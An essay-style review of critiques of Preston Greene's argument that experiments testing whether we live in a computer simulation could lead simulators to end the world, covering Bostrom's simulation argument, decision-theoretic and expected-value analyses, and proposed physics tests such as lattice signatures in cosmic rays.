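# Criticisms of Preston Greene's Simulation Termination Argument

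## Greene's argument that testing the simulation hypothesis is dangerous

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that our world is a computer simulation. Physicists have proposed experiments to test it, such as looking for telltale irregularities in cosmic rays. The philosopher Preston Greene argues that such an experiment, a simulation probe, could lead the simulators to end our world and everyone in it. Greene calls this outcome termination, and he thinks nobody should run a probe without weighing that risk.

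Greene was teaching at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore when he made the argument. Most of the publications listed under his name on PhilPeople, a directory of academic philosophers, concern rational choice and the different weight people give to past and future experiences. He set out the full argument in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (Greene, 2020), which the journal *Erkenntnis* published online in November 2018 and in print in its 2020 volume. The argument reached a far larger public on 10 August 2019, when the *New York Times* published Greene's opinion essay *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2019), whose headline continued "Let's Not Find Out".

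### The simulation argument

Greene's reason for taking the hypothesis seriously comes from Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argued that at least one of three propositions is true:

1. Humanity is very likely to go extinct before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, at which it would have vastly greater technological powers.
2. Any posthuman civilisation is extremely unlikely to run many simulations of its own history, or of variations on that history.
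3. We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

The argument concerns ancestor simulations with conscious inhabitants. Greene offers a conservative estimate that one computer could simulate all of human history a million times every second. If civilisations survive to build such machines and care to use them this way, simulated people with lives like ours will vastly outnumber unsimulated ones, and anyone who cannot tell which group they belong to should conclude that they are probably simulated. The argument assumes that a mind can run on a computer as well as on a brain. It also assumes what Bostrom calls a bland indifference principle, that we should spread our confidence evenly over everyone we might be, given what we know.

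Bostrom's simulation argument leaves open which of the three propositions is true. Greene reads Bostrom as recommending that we split our confidence between them, which gives a probability of about one third that we live in an ancestor simulation. In *Simulation Expectation*, Thomas (2024) also interprets Bostrom as arriving at a probability near one third. However, in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (Bostrom, 2025), Bostrom assigns the hypothesis a "substantial probability" and declines to give a number, partly because a number would suggest more precision than he has. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, published in *Analysis*, cites an earlier figure of his of about 20 per cent. The one-third figure reflects ignorance about which proposition is true and is not based on any measurement, but Greene's warning requires only a probability too large to ignore.

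Readers who reject the simulation argument outright need not consider Greene's warning. *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (Saad, 2023) collects the usual reasons for rejecting it, including the claims that simulated beings would not be conscious and that the indifference principle is false. Someone who gives the simulation hypothesis no probability has nothing to fear from a test and, as Greene remarks, no interest in one, because they are already certain of the result.

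### The case against probes

For everyone else, the argument runs in five steps:

1. We may be living in an ancestor simulation.
2. If we are, the simulators quite possibly run it for research, to learn what would have happened had their past gone differently.
3. If we discovered that we are simulated, the discovery would change the course of our history and spoil the data.
4. The simulators might then end the simulation.
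5. That loss would be many times greater than the value of knowing the truth.

Greene calls the research tool in the second step a counterfactual historical simulation. For example, a historian who wants to know what caused the First World War must simulate it very many times with slightly different starting points and look for trends, whereas someone who wants to experience the war for fun needs only one run, or a few. People today are interested in simulations for both research and entertainment, but research requires far more runs. Greene infers that we are no more likely to be in a simulation run for entertainment than in one run for research. This modest inference assumes that posthuman curiosity resembles ours, though he admits that posthuman curiosity is hard to predict.

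People in an unsimulated history could never find genuine proof that they are simulated, so a world that finds such proof has departed from the history under study. Under Greene's third step, this damages the data only if the discovery significantly affects human affairs. Greene also makes an exception for simulations designed to study how people respond to the discovery.

Greene supports the fourth step with an analogy to ordinary computing. Programmers usually kill and restart a misbehaving program because that is simpler and safer than altering it while it runs. Simulators could in principle intervene instead, for instance by changing the psychology of the people inside. But an intervention of that size would depart further from natural law and make the run just as useless for answering the original question.

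The last step compares values, and Greene supports it by appealing to how scientists already behave. His premise, which he calls the scientific-conduct premise, is that running an experiment is irrational unless it is "exceedingly improbable" that it would destroy us. He believes this principle is deeply ingrained in modern science, and cites the safety debate over the Large Hadron Collider as a case where people reasoned this way.

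Greene's argument draws much of its persuasive force from two analogies. In the first, a person tests whether a gun is loaded by playing a single round of Russian roulette. If the gun does not fire, which Greene calls the "boring" result, the person has gained weak evidence that it is empty. For a six-chamber revolver that is equally likely to be empty or to hold one bullet, surviving one pull raises the chance that it is empty from 50 per cent to about 55. If the gun does fire, the "shocking" result, the person learns that it was loaded but dies. On Greene's account, testing whether we live in a simulation has similar outcomes. We would learn almost nothing from a null result, because a simulation could always be good enough to hide itself. A positive result would be momentous, but it might get us terminated. Unlike a gunshot, however, a discovery would kill us only if the simulators chose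 to respond that way.

The second analogy, from Greene's newspaper essay, concerns what the simulators would choose to do. Patients in a drug trial must not know who is receiving the drug and who the placebo. If they find out, the trial is pointless and the researchers have to cancel it. This explains why simulators might want us ignorant better than it explains why they would destroy us, because patients survive the cancellation of a trial. Greene's argument requires simulators who care about clean data as a trial designer does but lack the designer's duties to the subjects. In the paper, he answers that moral beliefs differ so widely even now that nobody can predict those of posthumans well enough to rule out termination.

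The comparison also shows why Greene worries about experiments but not about philosophical reasoning. Patients in both arms of a trial can wonder whether they are on the placebo without ruining the trial. Similarly, Bostrom points out that simulated and unsimulated civilisations will both think of the simulation argument and draw the same conclusions from it, so reasoning about the hypothesis does not make them diverge. Bostrom otherwise agrees with Greene that if a clear experimental test existed, we should probably not perform it, though he adds that such a test looks difficult to design.

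### How strongly Greene puts it

Greene's paper is more cautious than its reputation suggests. He describes his conclusions as provisional and termination as one possibility among many. He writes that probes "may have negative expected value" and that more reflection is needed before anyone can reasonably regard their expected value as positive. He grants that simulators might reward us for finding out, and that this hope, added to the value of the knowledge, could in principle justify a probe, though he knows of nobody who has seriously defended one that way. If the steps of his argument hold, physicists who want to run these experiments bear the burden of proof and must say something about the risk.

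In the *New York Times*, Greene calls the same experiments a "catastrophically bad idea" that could annihilate the universe, and hopes that nobody will ever conduct them. He writes that the results will be "either extremely uninteresting or spectacularly dangerous", and presents this as the one certainty in a speculative field. He omits the paper's exception for simulations that study discovery and its mention of a possible reward. Some of these differences are normal for a short opinion piece, but with "spectacularly dangerous" he asserts that simulators would probably respond to a discovery by ending the simulation, which he only asks readers to consider in the paper.

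### A formula for the value of a probe

Greene gives no formula for the expected value of a probe. The following one is a reconstruction, not his:

**Net value of a probe = B + P(D) × [K − (q − r) × L]**

B is the experiment's ordinary scientific value, apart from anything it implies about simulations. D is the discovery that we are simulated, and P(D) is the probability that the experiment leads to it. K is the value of knowing, and L is the loss from termination, which Greene takes to be enormous but finite. The probability that the simulators end the simulation after a discovery is q. The probability that they end it because they were waiting for a discovery that never came is r.

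The formula comes from comparing two policies, running the probe and not running it. If there is a discovery to make, running the probe brings K and an expected loss of q × L, while not running it brings an expected loss of r × L. If there is no discovery to make, the policies differ only by B. Saad lists several other things that could end a simulation, from using too much computing power to the simulators' moral disapproval. These cancel out of the comparison as long as the probe does not affect them. Saad also notes that philosophers disagree about whether awareness of being simulated would be a trigger at all, which is a disagreement about the size of q.

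Greene's roulette reasoning corresponds to setting B and r at zero, which leaves P(D) × (K − q × L). P(D) scales the benefit and the danger equally, so it doesn't affect whether the result is positive or negative. If termination would be a million times worse than the knowledge is good, the probe is a bad bet whenever q exceeds one in a million, whether the chance of a discovery is one in three or one in a trillion. A probe therefore can't be defended solely on the grounds that it will probably find nothing.

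It becomes a defence once the experiment has some other use. Let B be 1, K be 10, L be a million and q one per cent, with r still zero. The bracket is then −9,990, and the probe is worth running if the chance of a discovery is below roughly one in ten thousand. Greene calls the value of the boring result negligible, which is fair if its only value is what it tells us about simulations, but a measurement of cosmic rays may also teach physicists about the rays themselves.

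A low P(D) counts for more under the scientific-conduct premise than under the roulette reasoning. The premise limits the acceptable chance that an experiment destroys us, which is P(D) × q, so the less likely discovery is, the easier it is to stay under the limit. Greene suggests, with colliders in mind, that even a .001 per cent chance of disaster would call for extreme rewards. Suppose we are simulated with probability one third, the probe would detect this one time in a thousand, and the simulators would respond by terminating us one time in ten. The chance of disaster is then about .003 per cent, which is too high. If the probe would detect a simulation only one time in a hundred thousand, the chance falls well below Greene's figure. These inputs are invented, and nobody has better ones, but they show that Greene relies on two standards that can lead to different conclusions about the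 same experiment.

### Margaret and the basement level

The longer part of Greene's paper concerns a different danger, building ancestor simulations ourselves. Every simulation ultimately runs on computers at the basement level, the reality that is not simulated. If simulated people build simulations, and the people in those build more, the demand on the basement computers grows without limit. The simplest way to prevent this is to end any simulation whose inhabitants are about to build their own.

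Greene examines the resulting choice through an imaginary computer scientist, Margaret, who writes a program that will simulate millions of versions of her past life. To prevent endless nesting, the program terminates any version in which the simulated Margaret decides to run the program herself, and lets the others live out a natural lifespan. After writing it, Margaret wonders whether she is one of the simulated versions. Greene assigns running the program a value of 1 if she is at the basement level and −1 if she is simulated. Not running it has a value of 0 in both cases.

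Margaret's decision is peculiar because it is also evidence about whether she is simulated. The simulated Margarets have the same reasons as the original, so if she runs the program, the original probably did too, and she is almost certainly one of the copies. With a million copies who all choose alike, the expected value of running it is very nearly −1 under evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by what one should expect given that one performs it. Causal decision theory considers only what the act would bring about, and it gives no stable answer here, because running the program looks more dangerous the more Margaret inclines to run it and safer the more she inclines against it. Greene considers running it intuitively irrational in any case. If Margaret expects to refrain, for reasons the original would share, she should conclude that nobody ever ran the program and that she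 is not simulated.

The step from Margaret to humanity is open to dispute. Greene and Bostrom both hold that if we were about to switch on our own ancestor simulations, this would be strong evidence that we are simulated. Thomas objects that most simulated worlds may contain no simulations. He imagines a basement world that runs 100 simulations, each of which runs 100 more, so that 99 per cent of the worlds run none. Finding simulations in one's own world is then evidence against being simulated, though far from decisive. In his example, it cuts the odds of being simulated from 10,100 to 1 down to 100 to 1.

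A larger difficulty is that the two halves of Greene's paper are in tension. He writes that the Margaret model, applied to the actual world, would show that we should believe we exist at the basement level and should refrain from creating ancestor simulations. But at the basement level there are no simulators to shut us down, so a test is harmless. The better his argument against building simulations works, the less reason there is to fear testing whether we are in one. This is an inference from Greene's paper, and he does not draw it himself. The closest published argument is in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, which treats Greene's termination risk as a reason to expect that posthuman civilisations will not run ancestor simulations, and hence that we are less likely to be in one. It does not extend the point to tests.

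Greene can reply that he offers Margaret's reasoning only as a starting point. He lists ways in which real simulators might escape it: they might not mind annihilation much, they might decide irrationally, or the technology might become so cheap that any individual could use it. Some probability that we are simulated therefore remains, and because the loss L is so large, a small probability may be enough for his argument. But this reply weakens his forecast of what simulators would do after a discovery. The remaining simulators are those who went ahead despite Margaret's reasons, or who had some assurance about their own position that we lack. Greene bases his forecast on the habits of present-day researchers and programmers, and it is a poor fit for people who had already ignored the caution he attributes to science.

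## Would simulators end a world that discovered the truth?

Braddon-Mitchell and Latham (2024) give the most detailed challenge to Greene's forecast in *Ancestor simulations and the Dangers of Simulation Probes*, which *Erkenntnis* first published online in 2022. They argue that we have no reason to fear finding out that we are simulated. Each of their objections is meant to hold even if the ones before it fail. They recommend using a simulation probe if anyone ever develops one.

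### Simulators who are themselves simulated

Greene's forecast is about simulators who want to know how their own past might have gone. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham think most arguments of this kind assume that the simulators live at the basement level, which is not itself simulated, and care only about what could happen there. They doubt both assumptions. If simulations are common enough for us to be in one, simulated societies probably build simulations too, and our simulators may belong to such a society. People who know or suspect that they are simulated would be curious about what happens to a society that discovers it is simulated.

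The chance that our simulators live at the basement level depends on how many levels of reality there are. If there are n levels, counting the basement, and we are equally likely to be on any of the n − 1 simulated ones, the chance is 1/(n − 1). That is 1 with two levels, 1/2 with three, and 1/9 with ten.

But levels probably should not count equally. The indifference principle behind the simulation argument spreads our confidence evenly over people, and some levels may hold far more people than others. Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, describe a simulated 23rd century that runs thousands of simulations of the 22nd century, each of which runs thousands of simulations of the 21st. There would then be millions of worlds like ours, and all their simulators would themselves be simulated. In Thomas's example of a basement world that runs 100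 simulations, each running 100 more, only 100 of the 10,100 simulated worlds, or about 1 per cent, have simulators at the basement level. Counting levels equally would give 50 per cent.

Limits on computing, however, are a reason to think that our simulators are at the basement level. Every nested simulation uses up the basement computers, and Greene suggests that the simulators might prefer to use all their computing for simulations that contain no others. A simple calculation, which none of these authors gives, shows that the disagreement depends on how much computing goes to nested simulations. Let f be the fraction of the basement computing for simulated people that runs people in nested simulations. If every simulated person takes the same amount of computing, the chance that our simulators are at the basement level is 1 − f, however many levels there are. If nesting takes a tenth of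 the computing, the chance is 90 per cent. In Thomas's example nesting takes about 99 per cent of the computing, so the chance is about 1 per cent.

Braddon-Mitchell and Latham expect as many levels of simulation as the basement computers can support, partly because a society that starts building simulations would be an interesting thing to simulate. They also stress how little anyone knows about the limits, which depend on how much detail a simulation can omit and on the laws of physics at the basement level. Bostrom expects that most civilisations are simulated but never run simulations of their own. This doesn't settle the matter in Greene's favour, because most of the worlds in Thomas's example fit that description, and all of those are run by simulators who are themselves simulated.

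Even if our simulators know that they are simulated, they might not want us to find out that we are. Greene made this reply to Braddon-Mitchell and Latham, who report it in a note that Edge quotes in *Testing the Simulation Hypothesis* (2024). His example is a researcher who wants to know how a mid-21st-century paedophilia scandal might go in a world that has not yet discovered it is simulated. The discovery would disrupt that study, whatever the researcher believes about their own world. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham accept this, but answer that simulators could be interested in countless things, and that different events would disrupt each study. The scandal would disrupt a study of the discovery itself, for example, because it might mask the discovery's usual effects.

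This answer shows that any event could spoil somebody's research, but some events would spoil much more than others. A scandal would disturb a few lines of inquiry, while proof that the world is a simulation might disturb most research on the society that found it. Greene already exempts simulations designed to study the discovery. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham's case that probes are safe requires such simulations to be a large share of the total, which nobody has shown. Edge argues that they would be valuable because researchers who only ever observe people ignorant of their situation have a restricted sample. He would protect a population that had worked out the truth if he were in the researchers' place. That is plausible if such populations are scarce, but less so if the researchers have millions of them.

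### How much a discovery would change

Even if the simulators care only about unsimulated worlds, Braddon-Mitchell and Latham deny that a discovery would do much damage to the data. They start from Greene's concession that the simulation hypothesis is a claim about what the world is made of and does not make it an illusion. Trees and hands exist even if they consist of bits. After the discovery, people would still face climate change, pandemics and war. Climate scientists would have no new reason to change subject, nor would aspiring social workers have one to take up physics. Australia's war against the emus would still be useful to simulators interested in it. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham expect at most a shift of interest within fundamental physics.

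Our behaviour could change even if our ordinary beliefs remained true. News that an asteroid will hit the Earth next year would change how people act without changing their beliefs about trees and hands. Discovering that we live in a simulation might also give people new reasons to act, because they would learn that somebody built their world and may be able to end it. Some would try to attract the simulators' attention, and others would try to stop them. Greene's warning would add to the disruption, because anyone who believed it would think the world was now in danger.

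Braddon-Mitchell and Latham consider one worry of this kind, raised by a referee, that people who learned that agents had created their world might stop feeling that they make their own decisions. They reply that interfering with people's decisions would make the simulation useless to the simulators, so the discovery gives no reason to feel less free. One of them has early data suggesting that the idea of outside control has very little effect on people's sense of free will, though they give the data little weight. They also point out that many people, perhaps most, already believe that a creator made the world.

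The comparison shows that people can hold such a belief and lead ordinary lives, but it is weaker evidence of how they would react to a sudden proof. Religious beliefs have spread over centuries, together with institutions that tell believers what follows from them. A proof that we are simulated would reach believers and atheists at about the same time, and neither group would have a tradition to draw on about what the simulators wanted. Religion has also had a considerable effect on history. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham say it is unclear how much of that effect comes from belief in a creator and how much from the cultural baggage around it, but if that is unclear, they can't infer that the belief alone does little.

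People's reactions would depend largely on how the proof arrived. A message in the sky would be hard to ignore, but an anomaly in cosmic rays that physicists argued over for decades might trouble most people no more than quantum mechanics does.

### Mistaken proofs at the basement level

Even a discovery that changed history might interest researchers who study unsimulated worlds, because people there could wrongly come to believe that they are simulated. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham imagine two laboratories in an unsimulated world. One runs probes in the hope of showing that its world is a simulation. Scientists at the other are fairly sure that it is not, but they want to know what would happen if their rivals announced convincing evidence that it was. They can learn this by watching a simulated laboratory correctly discover that its world is a simulation. People respond to what they believe,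 so a simulated society with a genuine proof should behave much like an unsimulated one with a mistaken proof.

The paper adds that any study of what would have happened otherwise begins with some departure from what did happen. To learn what would follow if a needle on an instrument had pointed the other way, researchers need something to move the needle. At the basement level this could be an experimental error or a quantum fluke, and in the simulation it could be a successful probe. The consequences can still be useful to study even if their cause could only occur in a simulation.

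This is a good answer to the claim that a discovery must ruin the data, but it leaves out how often discoveries would happen. Convincing false proofs would presumably be rare at the basement level, whereas a flaw in the simulation software could lead to a genuine proof in every run whose inhabitants looked for it. In Greene's example of researchers studying how world wars affect political systems, random oddities would tend to average out over a million runs. But a discovery that occurred in most of the simulated histories, and in almost none of the unsimulated ones they represent, would bias the results, and the researchers would have to discard everything after it.

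Simulators could keep all the data from before the discovery. A discovery made this century cannot spoil a study of what caused the First World War, because that part of the simulation is already complete. Greene's argument therefore applies only to simulators who still need results from our future.

Simulators could also discard the later data without ending the world that produced it. Greene estimates that one computer could run all of human history a million times a second. At that speed, leaving a spoiled simulation running might take very few resources, at least until its inhabitants began to use far more computing power. But the speed also makes it less likely that somebody would take pity on us, because nobody could consider a million histories a second one by one. The chance of termination after a discovery, q, would therefore depend largely on the rule the simulators had written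 in advance.

### Crashes

A probe might also end the world accidentally, by pushing the software into a state its programmers had not foreseen. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham reply that this would be poor programming, and that a badly written simulation could fail in many circumstances, so they see no reason to single out probes. They add that, if anything, the programmers may have taken extra care over such an interesting event. They give the same reply to the possibility that a probe would change the apparent laws of nature.

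There is some reason to single out these probes, since they look for places where the simulation's shortcuts show, and errors may be more likely there. But cosmic rays reach the Earth whether or not anyone measures them. Measuring them puts a new demand on the software only if the simulation fills in details when somebody looks, as Bostrom thinks one could. If it does, physicists already make such demands whenever they take a precise measurement.

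Braddon-Mitchell and Latham stress that all of their objections would have to fail for a probe to be dangerous. This would be more reassuring if the objections were independent. The arguments about simulated simulators and mistaken proofs both assume that simulators are curious about discoveries, so both fail if the simulators have narrower interests.

### Simulators who could fake the result

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, answered Greene's newspaper essay with a simpler objection in *Don’t Fear The Simulators*, published on Slate Star Codex in 2019. The simulators can respond to a discovery only if they notice it. Alexander expects them to have an automatic monitor that tracks everything in our world, because anyone who can simulate billions of people must have almost free labour and excellent data processing. Such a monitor would detect a planned experiment in advance, at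 least through coverage in the *New York Times*, and could fake the result. He says Greene's argument requires simulators who notice a discovery immediately but cannot act on a warning that a major newspaper published years earlier.

Alexander adds that if the simulators run thousands or millions of worlds, others have probably thought of the same experiment before us, and he doubts that the simulators would keep destroying those worlds without ever fixing the flaw. He also expects them to care about simulation philosophy, which would be a normal part of any advanced culture, including the one they are trying to reproduce. This last point shows only that they should tolerate speculation, which Greene doesn't consider dangerous.

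A possible reply from Greene's paper is that modifying a simulation can make it useless for research. His examples, however, are changes to the laws of physics that would stop simulation computers from working, and changes to human psychology that would stop people from wanting to build them. He admits that it is hard to know what counts as a large divergence, but altering one instrument reading so that our experiment finds nothing looks small by comparison. It would also make the simulation more accurate, because the same experiment finds nothing in the unsimulated history that the researchers want to study. Greene's worry therefore does not apply here, and faking the result would save the data that termination would throw away.

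Edge similarly suggests that the simulators could make the detecting machine break down every time. This would be a smaller intervention than deleting a universe, but it would match the basement level less closely than a false null result would, since the machine there would presumably work. Bostrom (2025) lists further options, including altering data files and editing the brains of people who had seen something suspicious. Editing brains would be a larger intervention than breaking the machine, but still a small one if only a few physicists had seen the result.

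Greene can still argue that simulators might be able to hide the truth but not bother. A commenter under Alexander's essay, who ran hundreds of thousands of simulations in graduate school and scrapped most of them, imagines our simulator as a graduate student who isn't watching. Such a student might never notice a discovery. The danger comes from a simulator who has set up an automatic check and finds it easier to delete a failed run than to repair it. Deleting failed runs makes sense if failures are rare, because losing one run in a million hardly matters. But if most runs fail in the same way, the simulator loses most of the data and has a strong reason to fix the software. An obvious experiment, which any society with our physics would try, is therefore probably safer than an obscure one.

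The simulators could also go back and repair the damage. Turchin and colleagues list awareness of being simulated as a cause of termination, except when the simulation is "rewound and corrected". They consider termination over an observed glitch much less likely than termination for using too much computing power, which Alexander also treats as the more serious concern. Rewinding would still harm the people inside. Another of Alexander's commenters notes that a backup from before your birth would do little to help you. If the simulators went back a week, everyone would lose that week, and they would lose more if the restored people are not the same people as those who lived through it.

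### Simulators who are not our descendants

Turchin and colleagues think that aliens are more likely to be simulating us than our descendants are, since any advanced civilisation might simulate creatures unlike itself. In that case we would not be in an ancestor simulation. They list eleven possible purposes for a simulation, including historical research, the purpose Greene discusses. They consider entertainment, resurrecting the dead, and research into why we see no sign of other civilisations to be among the most probable. Simulators who wanted to resurrect people would move them to an afterlife when the simulation ended, so termination would be no great loss. Most of the other probable types would end within a few hundred years whatever we did, so testing whether we are in a simulation would risk only the remaining time.

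The online essay *Our Reality* proposes another research motive. In its scenario, the simulator is a paperclip maximizer, an imagined superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The AI simulates evolved species to work out what kinds of AI they would create, and so what rivals it might meet in space.

Greene's worry about spoiled data would still apply if the simulators were aliens. Anyone who wants to know how often real civilisations destroy themselves needs simulated ones that behave like real ones, and learning that they are simulated could change how they behave. But alien researchers studying this question might not care about changes to our politics or religion as long as the discovery did not affect our chances of survival. We also have less reason to expect aliens to delete a spoiled run, because the evidence that simulators would do so comes from the habits of human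 programmers.

In 2026 the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, arguing that most simulated experience would be far more chaotic than ours, asked why we should be entitled to any prior views about the simulators' aims and interests. He added that the computers might have arisen by chance, with nobody running them. His question applies equally to Greene and his critics, because Braddon-Mitchell and Latham have no more evidence that simulators are curious about discoveries than Greene has that they want clean data. If we know nothing about the simulators' aims, we cannot say whether q is greater than r, the chance that they would end the simulation because we had failed to discover the truth.

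As evidence of how actual simulators behave, Turchin and colleagues note that the world had not ended after about 20 years of discussion of the simulation argument. They regard this as weak evidence that simulators tolerate such discussion, because if less tolerant simulators had ended their worlds, nobody would be left in those worlds to report it. It is even weaker evidence that simulators would tolerate probes, because so far they have only had to tolerate discussion.

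## Could any experiment show that we are simulated?

The proposal that prompted Greene's paper comes from particle physics. In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) asked what traces we might find if our simulators used the same methods as physicists today. To calculate the strong nuclear force on a computer, physicists replace continuous space and time with a grid of points. The regions they simulate are only a few femtometres across, a few times the size of a proton. Beane and colleagues extrapolated the growth of these calculations to regions as large as a cell and then a person, and supposed that somebody might eventually simulate a universe in the same way.

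### Looking for a grid in cosmic rays

A grid has preferred directions. On a cubic grid, a particle moving along an axis has a slightly different relation between energy and momentum from one moving diagonally. The difference is negligible at ordinary energies and grows as the particle nears a maximum energy, which depends on the spacing of the grid points. Beane and colleagues therefore looked to cosmic rays, some of which have far more energy than anything physicists can produce.

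Ordinary physics limits the energy of cosmic rays from distant sources. Above a certain energy, protons collide with faint radiation left over from the early universe and lose energy. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of advanced technology, puts this cutoff at about 5 × 10¹⁹ electronvolts. The 2012 preprint gives a figure about ten times higher, but the argument only needs a rough value. If the grid were coarse enough, it would set the limit instead. The cutoff would vary across the sky, and the directions of the most energetic cosmic rays would reflect the shape of a cube. If the grid were much finer, the collisions would limit the protons' energy first and hide the grid's effect.

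Observatories do detect fewer cosmic rays near the expected cutoff. Beane and colleagues infer that the points of any such grid are at most about 10⁻¹² femtometres apart, which corresponds to an energy of 10¹¹ gigaelectronvolts (GeV). This rules out coarser grids, but a finer one could exist. A grid spaced at the Planck length, the scale at which physicists expect current theories of space to fail, would be about 60 million times finer than the bound, and cosmic rays would not reveal it.

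The paper also discusses an anomaly in the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. In 2012 the measured value differed from the theoretical one by about 3.6 standard deviations. A grid could explain the gap if its spacing corresponded to about 3.6 × 10⁷ GeV. But that spacing is about ten times coarser than measurements of the strength of electromagnetism allow, and nearly 3,000 times coarser than the cosmic-ray bound. More conventional new physics could also have explained the gap. The first evidence of a simulation would probably also be a small discrepancy with several possible causes.

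These results depend on assumptions about the simulators' methods. Beane and colleagues assume a classical computer and a uniform cubic grid. For the laboratory measurements, they also assume the least computationally demanding version of the technique, without the corrections that physicists now routinely apply. They concede that only the very earliest simulations would probably lack such corrections. Bostrom sees little reason to expect advanced simulators to use such a crude method, and calls a uniform grid across the observable universe "wildly computationally profligate". Greene relies on Beane and colleagues' more general claim that simulators with finite resources must divide up space, and that this division might be observable. But finite resources only force simulators to take shortcuts of some kind, and a grid is one possibility.

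Thomas Campbell, Houman Owhadi and colleagues proposed a different test in *On Testing the Simulation Theory* (2017). They reasoned that a simulation might save computing power, as a video game does, by determining an outcome only when an observer can learn of it. Their experiments are versions of the double-slit experiment in which a detector registers each particle's path but nobody can ever read the record. An interference pattern would support the simulation hypothesis, because standard quantum mechanics predicts that detection alone destroys the pattern.

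Beane and colleagues ran a partial test in 2012, when they compared the grid hypothesis with existing data and found no grid. Greene nevertheless wrote in his 2019 newspaper essay, as quoted by Edge, that nobody had yet conducted any of the experiments he was warning about, and in 2026 *The Search for Technosignatures* still described the cosmic-ray signal as a prediction. A fuller test would compare the cutoff in different parts of the sky, using cosmic rays that observatories record for other reasons.

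### What an anomaly would prove

Greene thinks an experiment could show that we are simulated but not that we aren't, because simulators could program any observation into a simulation. He argues that an anomaly could show that we are simulated whether or not the anomalous observations are accurate. If they are accurate, they reveal a reality that is not the basement level, and if they are illusions, the simulation's program created them.

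This dilemma leaves out a third possibility, that the observations are accurate and the basement level has surprising physics. Physicists have considered theories in which ordinary, unsimulated space consists of points about a Planck length apart. Beane and colleagues call a difference between directions in space a solid indicator of a grid, "although not the only one". A background field that picks out a direction would have a similar effect, though experiments have ruled out the simpler versions. Greene could make his dilemma valid by defining an anomaly as something that cannot happen at the basement level, but physicists could not then tell from the data alone whether they had found one.

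Seeing a grid would arguably favour the simulation hypothesis. In most theories with a natural grid, quantum effects produce violations of relativity that experiments would have noticed, unless many quantities happen to cancel. Beane and colleagues argue that a simulation avoids this problem, just as present-day grid calculations do. If they are right, we are more likely to see a grid in a simulated world than in an unsimulated one.

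How far it should rise depends on three numbers that nobody knows. The table shows some illustrative cases, calculated with Bayes' rule.

| Probability of a simulation beforehand | Chance of an anomaly if simulated | Chance of an anomaly if not | Probability after a null result | Probability after an anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1% | 0.1% | 33.1% | 83% |
| 1/3 | 1% | 1% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
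| 1/3 | 50% | 0.1% | 20% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.99% | 9% |

In the first case, an anomaly is strong evidence but not proof, since one anomaly in six would occur in an unsimulated world. Someone who began with 1 per cent confidence that we are simulated would still think it unlikely after seeing the same anomaly. The third case shows that a null result can be more interesting than Greene says. If half of all simulations would fail a test, passing it should noticeably lower our confidence that we are simulated, though never to zero. Greene is right that a null result from the cosmic-ray test would be boring, because so few simulations would fail that test.

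Other observations would leave less room for doubt. Bostrom imagines a window popping up in front of you with a message that you live in a simulation and a link to more information. But the simulators themselves would have opened that window, so they would be very unlikely to destroy us for reading it.

### Which results could alarm the simulators

Braddon-Mitchell and Latham distinguish three ways in which a probe can succeed:

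- A **causally successful** probe has a result that the same experiment would not have at the basement level.
- An **apparently successful** probe has the visible consequences of such a result, such as an unusual meter reading, whatever their cause.
- A **fully successful** probe succeeds in both ways, and the experimenters also know what would have happened at the basement level and that their own result differs.

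A causal success that nobody noticed would not trouble simulators who study human history, because people would carry on as before. An error mistaken for a success could also happen at the basement level. Greene's danger arises when a result that could not occur at the basement level also changes how people behave. This can happen without a full success. Physicists who were 83 per cent sure would not know that they were simulated, but they might still announce their finding and act on it. People might then try to communicate with the simulator or even control the simulation, which Beane and colleagues suggest would be interesting to consider if measurements fitted a simulation.

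If space is also a grid at the basement level, and the simulators have copied it faithfully, finding the grid is not even a causal success, because the unsimulated civilisation would find the same grid and the two histories would not diverge.

For the same reason, disputed evidence could be more dangerous than philosophical arguments that change people's minds far more. Greene presumes that most people consider the simulation hypothesis very unlikely before they encounter Bostrom's argument. The argument might raise someone's credence from 1 per cent to 33, while an anomaly might raise a physicist's only from 33 per cent to 40. But people at the basement level read the same argument and respond in the same way, whereas the anomaly occurs mostly in simulations. A series of small anomalies could gradually make a simulated history diverge from the real one, with no obvious point at which physicists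 should stop investigating. The danger would still depend on whether the dispute mattered to anyone outside physics.

Some empirical evidence that we are simulated is as safe as philosophical argument, because an unsimulated civilisation in the same position would draw the same conclusion. Bostrom points out, for example, that if humanity came close to technological maturity without facing any great danger, early extinction would look less likely and the simulation hypothesis more likely.

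### Arguments that we cannot be simulated

Two papers from 2025 claim to rule out the simulation hypothesis. If they are right, probes would have no simulation to detect. In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, the astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025) calculates the most information that a region of space can hold and the least energy needed to encode it. To simulate the visible universe down to the Planck length, simulators would need about 10³⁰ times more energy than the universe contains. To begin simulating the Earth alone in that detail, they would have to convert a whole star cluster into energy.

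Vazza's least demanding case is a coarser simulation of Earth. High-energy neutrinos pass through the planet to IceCube, a detector at the South Pole, and he takes their wavelength, about 10⁻²¹ centimetres, as the coarsest detail consistent with what we observe. Storing that much information would take only as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes, but running the simulation is much harder. Vazza estimates that even a black hole, which he treats as the best possible computer, would need between 4 × 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁵ seconds (roughly one million to 100 million years) to simulate one second. At such speeds, simulating Greene's million human histories a second would be impossible.

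Greene had already answered an argument of this kind. In 2017 the physicists Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin showed that classical computers cannot quickly simulate certain quantum systems, and news outlets reported that we do not live in a simulation. Greene replied that simulating a world is different from simulating observations of it. To rule out a simulation, physicists would have to show that no computer could produce what we observe, however hard it is to compute the quantum systems that we think cause it. The same reply works against much of Vazza's calculation. IceCube records flashes of light in the ice, and a program could generate convincing flashes without computing a neutrino's path through the Earth.

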